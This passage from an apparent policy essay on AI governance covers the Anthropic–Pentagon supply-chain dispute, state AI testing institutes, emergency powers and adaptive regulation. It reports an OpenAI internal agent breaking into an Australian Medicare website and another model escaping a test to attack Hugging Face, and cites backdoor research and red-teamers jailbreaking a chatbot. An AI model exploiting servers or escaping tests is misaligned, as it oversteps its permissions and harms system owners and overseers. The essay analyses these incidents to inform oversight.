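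The department argued that a supplier must not limit lawful operations. On February 24, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel production for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

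Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth then made formal designations under two laws on government purchasing. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it was challenging one in the appeals court in Washington and the other in a federal district court in California.

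### The district court ruling of August 27

Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252, the law at issue, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure and that the law did not let him ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

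The government relied essentially on a four-page memorandum written after the first two announcements. The stated risk was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department and outside cloud companies must test each new version before it replaces the old one. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

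The remaining claim was that the department couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had imposed the penalties without first giving it a hearing. The department's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, the department's chief negotiator had written to Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract.

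The record was less favourable to Anthropic on one point. According to the negotiator, Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Even so, a commander might reasonably object to having to phone a supplier during an attack.

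Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk reported that her ruling also covered final orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals court ruling of September 25

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The court was considering the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks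 is manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives.

The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the California decision under the other law. Katsas reasoned that if a company could enforce its contract through training, the military might be left with a defence system that failed to engage when needed. He pointed out that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. Lin's order describes only one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

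By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That concern has some basis, since *Sleeper Agents* shows that tests can miss what a developer has trained into a model, but it applies to every developer, including those that replaced Anthropic.

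The two courts interpreted the same events differently on the question of free speech. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The department kept negotiating after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. The timing suggests that the refusal set off the dispute, but it doesn't explain why the department's response went far beyond ending the contract, a fact central to Lin's finding of retaliation.

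Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. In passages quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a security threat. She believed Congress had meant the statute to cover sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety limits into its product.

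Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the judges to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

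If the September ruling stands, it could undermine AI that refuses unlawful orders. The majority considered what a supplier does to a product, not its reasons. A developer that trained its model to refuse to help with illegal arrests would also be limiting what the model does for the government. A court might treat that case differently, because the department had asked only for lawful uses. But adding such refusals voluntarily would be a large risk for a company, and the company would be much safer if Congress required them of every supplier.

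### Why several suppliers are not enough

Buying AI from several suppliers protects a government from depending on one company and makes it harder for a single hidden loyalty to spread through the whole state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend it for military AI in particular. Procurement officials provide this protection when they divide contracts, and they can strengthen it by having one company's model check another's work. The protection fails if the supposedly separate products run on the same underlying model or the same cloud.

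The Anthropic dispute also showed that a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard when the government can switch to another supplier. Michael said in June 2026 that the department had completed about two thirds of its move to other suppliers, and that it was installing systems from OpenAI and Google on classified networks with little disruption. Competition kept Anthropic from dictating terms to the military, but it also meant that Anthropic's refusal could not prevent either of the uses it objected to if another supplier was willing. A ruler with five independent suppliers needs only one to agree, so refusals can work as a safeguard only if the same minimum limits bind all of them.

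### Who should set the limits

Those who favour supplier limits argue that the law has not kept up with AI. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, made this case to the appeals court, describing how much data the defence department and other agencies collect and what AI could do with it. An agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person that reveal little until AI combines them. The developer also knows better than its customer where a model fails. The right to refuse work is an old check on power, like an official's right to resign.

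The case for leaving the decision to elected government is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to a supplier that stays in a critical role while reserving control over lawful uses. Another company might use the same control for worse ends, such as favouring a political party or extracting a higher price. According to the appeals court majority, quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, balancing the risks is up to the president and the defence secretary.

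This last step treats the executive as the whole elected government. Congress is elected too, and it could ban AI surveillance of Americans or require a human decision before an AI weapon kills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, takes this view. Its article, republished by Homeland Security Newswire as *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, condemned the retaliation but argued that people's privacy should not depend on closed negotiations between a company and the military.

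A statute has clear advantages over a contract. It binds every supplier, legislators debate it in public, and it remains in force when a company changes its mind or needs the money. Contract limits are still worth protecting as a stopgap until a legislature acts. The fairest protection is a modest rule that lets the government switch suppliers but not punish a company for saying no. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

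### Emergency powers

A ruler can evade most of these safeguards by declaring an emergency. Hegseth found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action under the 2018 law, so he excluded Anthropic without hearing from it first. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against interference with military technology during an active conflict.

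The court ruled on the exclusion's legality 206 days after Hegseth imposed it. By then, the department had replaced most of Anthropic's systems, so even a ruling against Hegseth would have come too late to preserve the earlier arrangement. Courts can move faster, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled against President Truman within eight weeks of his seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

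Governments can also control AI companies without using formal power. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, reports that the Trump administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 only after repeated rounds of negotiation, in which Anthropic demonstrated the classifiers (software that detects dangerous requests) and explained their limits. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that officials get involved in such decisions without any law that gives them the authority. They tell developers they want a say, and the developers agree, partly from fear of what might follow if they didn't.

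The government may have had good reasons to examine the model. But an informal request leaves no order for a court to review, has no expiry date, and does not identify an official who must answer for the decision. A formal emergency power can be safer than an informal one if the law limits it.

Rules for government AI should avoid a flaw in the American rules for national emergencies, which let the president decide how long to keep emergency powers. A declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one concerning Iran every year since 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses.

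For AI, a better rule would let the executive act alone for perhaps two weeks. The order would have to be in writing, appear in the log and name the official responsible. Only the legislature could extend it, and a court would hear any challenge within that time. The law should also separate the power to stop an AI system from the power to redirect it. Officials may need to halt a dangerous model within minutes, but they rarely need to retrain the army's AI that quickly, so changes to its instructions or loyalties should need several approvals even in an emergency. The power to stop a system also carries risk, because a president could use it to shut down the AI that a court or the opposition relies on.

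### Spreading state control among institutions

Leicht thinks more state control of the most capable AI systems will come despite its critics. States have always tried to monopolise technologies that threaten their monopoly on violence. When security officials ask whether someone could steal a model or remove its safeguards, companies can offer only probabilities and delays, which will not satisfy the officials. The printing press spread because no authority was strong enough to stop it. Modern states are much stronger, and the most capable AI depends on large data centres, scarce chips and investors whom governments can influence. A government that controls the best AI could also use it to watch for rivals, so its control might last.

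Leicht proposes accepting security controls but dividing them between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. This fits the narrow corridor better than either full state control or none. The main difficulty is that a government strong enough to lock down AI has little reason to share control once it has done so. Legislators would therefore have to write the division into law while the executive still needs their votes and the companies' cooperation. Leicht's prediction could also be wrong. He acknowledges that governments lost the fight over encryption, and openly available models may spread faster than officials can restrict them.

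*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sets out a broader scheme that treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It examines how AI shifts five kinds of power among these actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people believe), authoritative (the power to make binding decisions) and physical. It then proposes checks and balances spread over many centres and levels of government, modelled on federalism and the separation of powers.

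The scheme corrects the two-player model of state and society, which left out powerful companies. In the Anthropic dispute, for example, the department had authoritative and physical power, while Anthropic had epistemic power because it knew most about how Claude behaves. The department could exclude Anthropic but had difficulty judging its product. When two parties are equal in one kind of power, it can therefore be easy to miss a large inequality in another.

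Counting AI as a separate actor is more doubtful. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues stress that they are describing what AI systems do, not claiming that the systems are persons. The idea suits cases in which nobody directs the system. Leicht mentions an internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, without instructions. In a coup or a purge, though, the AI's power belongs to whoever commands it, and a ruler could use the idea of a fourth actor to shift blame to the AI. An official who instructs an AI system should answer for the result, just as one who gives orders to a soldier should.

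Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, because checks and balances need institutions that can already share power. Cryptographic keys, logs and law-following AI need such institutions too, so a country has to adopt them while its courts and legislature can still refuse the executive.

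## Keeping the state able to govern

Restraining a government's use of AI does little good if the government is too weak to do its job. The government also has to understand the most capable models, be able to use them, and protect its own computers against them. Each of the six main ways to build these abilities also gives the state some new power.

| Safeguard | Ability it preserves | New power for the state |
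|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Judging what companies claim about AI | Running powerful systems without outside contractors who might object |
| Public testing institutes | Finding dangers before release | Early knowledge of dangerous capabilities, which it could use itself |
| Assured access to models and computing power | Working on when a supplier withdraws | Forcing a company to supply AI, or doing without its consent |
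| Faster administration | Deciding cases as fast as they arrive | Enforcing more rules against more people |
| Defence of public systems | Keeping services and records safe | Knowing about security flaws that others have not fixed |
| Competition law | Changing suppliers and regulating them | Rewarding or punishing companies through merger decisions |

### Britain's testing institute

A government without technical staff has to take a developer's word for what a model can do. Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) partly to avoid this. AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote in its annual report (DSIT, 2026) that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and had access agreements with the major developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)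 describes four experts there trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. The institute hires from OpenAI and Google, so some of its staff know the developers' methods firsthand but may also be checking the work of friends or future employers.

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, order a repair or stop a release. It calls itself a research organisation and depends on developers' consent for access, which gives it a reason to soften its public criticism of them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. A legal right of access would make the institute more independent. The same law should forbid other parts of government from using models that developers provided for testing, especially versions without safeguards.

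Testing is also expensive. The institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Developers still spend far more. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day just on reviewing its agents' past actions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, the annual budget of the institute's American counterpart would last less than three weeks.

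### The American centre

That counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

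Its access to models is better than its budget suggests. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, so that testers can see what malicious users could do with a model (News Ghana, *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*).

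These agreements are voluntary, and no statute establishes the centre. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would change this (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Without a statute, the White House can reshape the centre as it likes. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. The next director resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre has since stopped publishing its research, and former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office.

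A White House official said three senior staff from the US AI testing centre were being moved to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The move might also bring the centre more money. But a president who sees the test results when Congress and the public do not gains an advantage over both. Publishing the results, without details that would help an attacker, would protect the centre's independence better than a larger budget.

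### The June 2026 order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, created a second route for examining models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, leads the assessment. Its director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

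The order expressly creates no mandatory licence. The administration had sought 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. It completed the detailed framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. The classified tests cover only hacking, so a model could pass them and still help someone make a biological weapon.

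*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but says it builds significant institutions. A company that sells to the government may also hesitate to refuse to take part after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their say over who counts as a trusted partner against companies in conflict with the administration. The public cannot check whether they do, because the tests and the threshold are secret. A law could keep the test questions classified but require the government to publish which models it examined, how long the examinations took, and why it excluded any partner.

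### Access that does not depend on one supplier

Anthropic's dispute with the defence department showed how suddenly a government and its AI supplier can stop working together. A government can prepare by writing long notice periods into contracts and keeping an openly available model running on its own computers. An agency could pay pensions for months using last year's model as a fallback, but it might need the newest one to find security flaws before attackers do.

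Computing power is harder to secure. Britain opened Isambard-AI, then its most powerful computer, in July 2025 with 5,448 advanced AI chips, while OpenAI uses about 7,000 for its review of past incidents alone. Britain also accepts help from the companies it tests. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that a new biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes the programme cheap to start, but it may struggle if either company later withdraws. Britain's AI minister, quoted in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), said the country cannot risk relying entirely on technology built overseas.

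A government with its own models and chips no longer has to worry that a supplier will refuse to serve it. It also loses whatever restraint such a refusal provided, so it needs the internal checks described in the previous section before it builds a large stock of models and chips.

Competition law can keep several suppliers in the market. An authority can block a merger, stop a dominant company from cutting off rivals, or require it to let customers move their data. In Carvalho's scenario, AI companies gain much of their power by buying firms in other industries, the kind of deal merger control exists to examine. But companies can also combine without merging. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Britain's competition authority spent 15 months considering the partnership before deciding in March 2025 that it had no power to review the deal, because Microsoft did not control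 OpenAI. Court cases take even longer. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won an order changing the company's conduct only in September 2025. Procurement officials can act sooner by refusing any contract that would make it hard to switch suppliers.

Competition law can also obstruct cooperation on safety. On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. Legislators could protect the exchange of safety information without letting companies agree on prices or divide up customers. If ministers could grant exemptions case by case,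 they could favour companies that support them.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it found a way to make the Medicare website's server follow its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

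By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email.

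| Interval | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 | Live monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A named recipient with a duty to pass it on |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 and said the company had wanted more facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. By then, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Nearly all of this evidence came from OpenAI, so the hearing could not establish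 whether the company had missed other breaches.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Kwon supported mandatory reporting, which the government is considering. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, as EU law does for breaches of personal data, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. But the requirement would not have helped in the weeks before OpenAI knew, when the flaw was open to anyone else who found it. A deadline that starts at discovery could also discourage companies from looking for breaches. The law should therefore also require developers to monitor their agents and keep records of what the agents do.

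Monitoring seems to help. Kwon said an alarm now sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. That allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). But someone who deliberately uses an agent to attack will not report it, so the state has to detect those intrusions itself.

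### Defending systems and speeding up services

Governments can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Two British pilot schemes helped identify and fix over a thousand potential flaws in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the October Budget added £70 million for a centre to monitor national weaknesses and £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. Such a unit could give ministers an account of a breach separate from the developer's.

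A list of unfixed software flaws is also useful for spying. The June order has the Treasury, the NSA and the American cyber defence agency set up a clearinghouse that finds flaws and coordinates repairs. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may sometimes prefer to leave a flaw unfixed. Requiring the clearinghouse to tell the owner of a public system about a flaw within days of finding it would protect hospitals and benefits agencies from that conflict of interest.

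The time AI has saved in government offices so far looks modest. In a British survey, 57 percent of DSIT's staff estimated that AI tools saved them an hour or more a week, against 27 percent across the civil service. The agency in the earlier example received 2,000 appeals a month but could decide only 1,100. If every official saved one hour in a 37-hour week, it could decide about 1,130. To avoid the backlog, the agency would have to let AI decide the low-stakes cases and have officials handle the rest.

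In the United States, an order of September 29 will give people one AI chatbot, on America.gov, for most large federal services except tax filing. This could save people hours of searching, but it could also let one office see everything a person asks of the government. The order leaves each agency in control of its own records, and the programme requires suppliers to retain no data. Both rules are worth putting into a statute, because a later president can rewrite an order.

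### Answering one question without opening the file

A government needs facts about people, but it often collects far more than it needs. Structured transparency means arranging access to information so that it answers a specific question without releasing the underlying data. Bullock and colleagues recommend technologies that protect privacy, and structured transparency is one of the most practical uses of these technologies in government.

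A housing benefit might be limited to people with savings below £16,000. A claimant usually proves she qualifies with bank statements, which also show an official where she shops, which doctor she pays and which causes she supports, although the agency only needs to know whether her savings are below the limit. If she has one account, her bank can send a signed answer. If she has accounts at three banks, none of them knows the total, but they can calculate it together without revealing any single balance. Each bank splits its balance into three random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two banks.

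| | Piece for bank A | Piece for bank B | Piece for bank C | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 2,100 | 9,400 | −6,500 | 5,000 |
| Bank B | −3,800 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 7,000 |
| Bank C | 8,900 | −7,300 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 7,200 | 6,700 | 1,100 | 15,000 |

Each bank adds the pieces it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to £15,000, so she qualifies. With further steps of the same kind, the banks can compare the total with £16,000 without revealing the total. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so a single piece reveals nothing about the balance. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation. In 2015 Estonian researchers used it to study whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. They linked about 10 million tax records with some 600,000 education records without anyone having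 to hand over a readable copy of either set.

The method has limits in a benefits agency. An official who can ask unlimited questions can work out the hidden figure. The official could ask whether the claimant's savings exceed £8,000, then ask about £4,000 or £12,000 depending on the answer, and by halving the range each time find the balance to the nearest pound in about 14 questions. The agency therefore has to limit the number of questions and log each one. The data can also be wrong. Under Robodebt, a bare "no" based on averaged income would have been even harder to dispute than a debt letter, so the claimant must be able to see the figures behind the answer. Finally, an official considering hardship needs to know more than whether someone is above a threshold. In those cases, the agency could open the full record with the claimant's consent.

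The technology also does not limit which questions the state can ask. "Has this person donated to the opposition?" is as narrow as a question about savings, and a system could answer it just as discreetly. Only a law that lists the permitted questions, and a court that can see the log, can prevent such misuse.

### Proving who someone is

AI makes it easy to create fake identities. Even before current models existed, they overwhelmed a US public consultation on internet rules in 2017. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, and that one college student had used software to submit over 7 million of them. An agency that cannot tell real claimants from fake ones will pay fraudsters or delay payments to everyone.

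Identity verification ties an account to one real person. Britain's GOV.UK One Login has around 12 million accounts. Its companion app, GOV.UK Wallet, now holds its first official credential, a digital card for military veterans. If well designed, such credentials could work like structured transparency by letting people prove that they are veterans, or over 18, without giving their names.

If every login passes through a central service that keeps a record, the same system can track when people claim benefits, see a doctor or comment on a proposed law. India's Supreme Court faced this problem in 2018 with Aadhaar, a biometric identity scheme that covers more than a billion people. It let the government require Aadhaar for welfare benefits, but stopped private companies from demanding it and barred the authorities from keeping login records for more than six months. Austria makes records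 harder to combine by giving each person a different identification number for each area of government.

Verification also shuts out some real people. If a system wrongly rejected 1 percent of 12 million users, it would lock out 120,000, many of them probably old, disabled or without recent identity documents. The safeguard therefore needs offices where people can prove their identity in person. Agencies should also not ask for proof of identity where they do not need it. An agency running a consultation may need to know that each comment comes from a different person, but it rarely needs to know who that person is.

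### The case against a more capable state

Critics of state power would object to most of this. Governments have often used their capacity against their own people, while state collapse caused by AI is still a forecast. A government also cannot choose who will later control the capacity it builds. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept detailed population registers for ordinary administrative reasons, and these recorded people's religion. After the German invasion in 1940, the occupiers used them to find Jews. About three quarters of the country's Jews were murdered, a far higher share than in France or Belgium, and historians count the registers among the reasons.

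The American testing centre is a milder recent example of how quickly control of a capacity can change. One administration created it to check AI for dangers, and the next removed a director over his ties to a company it was fighting. On this view, the safest course is to keep the state weak and let people rely on courts, encryption and competition among private providers.

The objection is strong, but keeping the state weak is also dangerous. Courts need a state that can enforce their rulings, and preserving competition requires an authority strong enough to challenge a dominant company. In Hammond's scenario, people who leave a failing state end up under private surveillance with fewer rights. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it also shows a real weakness in a rich country with a working government.

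The objection also applies much more to some capacities than to others. Fixing a flaw in a Medicare server gives a government no power over anyone. Testing models gives it little, provided the testers cannot pass the models on, but identity systems and linked records give it a great deal. A government that worries about its successors should therefore build its defences and testing institutes quickly and be slow to collect personal data. Not collecting the data is safer than promising never to misuse it, because a future government that wanted the database would have to build it from scratch, which takes time and is hard to hide from courts and voters.

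## Regulation that changes as AI changes

A government that can test AI models still needs rules that fit them. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and built it around particular uses of AI, such as hiring and border control. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which are not designed for one particular use. The Act came into force in August 2024. A month later, OpenAI released its first model that improved its answers by computing for longer, and the Act's main threshold does not measure that extra computation.

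### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can still change how it develops, but they know too little about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology, people have arranged their lives around it, and both resist change.

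Governments have often controlled the risks of new technologies despite this dilemma, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, examines why. Some new technologies did harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burned fuel, for example, and chemists already knew how its fumes behaved. Nuclear plants and airliners were too complex for anyone to analyse fully, but a small number of competent organisations ran them and built in several layers of protection. Regulators have struggled more when the harm depended on how people reacted to a technology, or when its abilities were broad and poorly defined.

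AGI would be hard to regulate for both of those reasons, but parts of the problem are easier. An AI agent that breaks into a server uses software flaws that security staff already understand, and only a few companies with very large data centres can train the most capable models. Regulators can act early on these parts while the wider effects remain uncertain.

Uncertainty also creates political pressure. The same article describes research on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish can be caught without depleting the stock. The industry presses officials to accept the most optimistic estimate, and the officials end up allowing too much fishing. AI developers have a similar interest in the most optimistic reading of a safety test.

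### The adaptive cycle

Collingridge favoured decisions that a government could cheaply reverse. Adaptive regulation applies this idea to the rules themselves by planning their revision in advance. It works as a cycle, illustrated here by a rule on AI models that can attack computer networks:

- Measure. Independent testers run every leading model through a set of simulated attacks each quarter.
- Compare. If a model completes more than half of the attacks, it has crossed a trigger, and the developer must restrict access to it within days.
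- Review. The regulator has 90 days to examine the evidence and hear from the developer and its critics.
- Revise. The regulator confirms, changes or lifts the restriction and publishes its reasons. It may also change the test if developers have learned to pass it without making their models safer.
- Let lapse. The restriction ends after a year unless the regulator renews it on new evidence.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that had committed from the beginning to re-examine a rule and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. They found 32 initiatives that claimed to revise old rules, but only five met both conditions. Six of the others were promises of a review every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules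 without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published studies of its old rules, but its staff could not recall anyone using them to change a rule.

Every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) attributes this partly to a mismatch between the goals of review and the institutions that carry it out. A review may be meant to check whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn about regulation in general. Usually the agency that wrote a rule reviews it alone, looking at relevance and cost. In an earlier version of the paper, Wiener and Bennear (2019) argued that this arrangement suits some goals, notably making that one rule cheaper, but not others. For example, an agency that studies only its own rule on AI in hiring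 won't learn whether a different kind of rule works better in lending.

Wiener's wider framework, as described in Harvard Kennedy School's seminar outline, includes how often rules are reviewed, who decides, and whether changes happen automatically or at an official's discretion. The network-attack rule above uses both kinds of change. The temporary restriction is automatic, so a developer cannot delay it by lobbying, but a person decides whether it becomes lasting. In Bullock and colleagues' version, AGI would adjust the rules in real time without a person making that decision.

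### Air pollution limits

McCray and colleagues consider the American limits on air pollution the most fully developed example. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review its limit for each major pollutant every five years. Its research staff summarise the science, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before the agency's policy officials consider whether to change the limit. In all five programmes, McCray and colleagues found that the people who assess the evidence work somewhat separately from those who decide how to act on it.

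The reviews changed which particles the agency regulated as well as the limits it set. It began by regulating all the particles in smoke, moved to those under 10 micrometres when studies tied smaller particles more closely to illness, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think the review schedule encourages research, because few will fund studies of a question that the government has closed.

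The agency rarely kept to the schedule. According to Legal Planet's *The Long, Slow Path to Improved Air Quality Standards* (2013), it revised its limit on fine particles in October 2006, four years after the legal deadline and only after a consent decree had required it to propose standards. The outside specialists had recommended 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre, but the agency kept 15. In February 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington sent that limit back for further work (D.C. Circuit, 2009). The agency lowered it to 12 in December 2012.

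The legal deadline still mattered, because people outside the agency could enforce it in court. But a procedure that took more than ten years to produce one overdue review could not keep up with AI.

In aviation, accidents trigger safety reviews, rather than set dates. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board go to the site of every civil aviation accident, look for the cause and recommend changes. The board was once part of the transport department. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, amid charges that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. Congress then made the board independent. The board has made well over 10,000 recommendations, according to a count cited by McCray and colleagues, and the authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of them. An AI investigator with similar independence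 could have established what happened in the Medicare breach without relying on OpenAI's account. But accidents make poor triggers when the first one could be catastrophic, so the aviation board also studies near misses.

### How fast the rules would have to change

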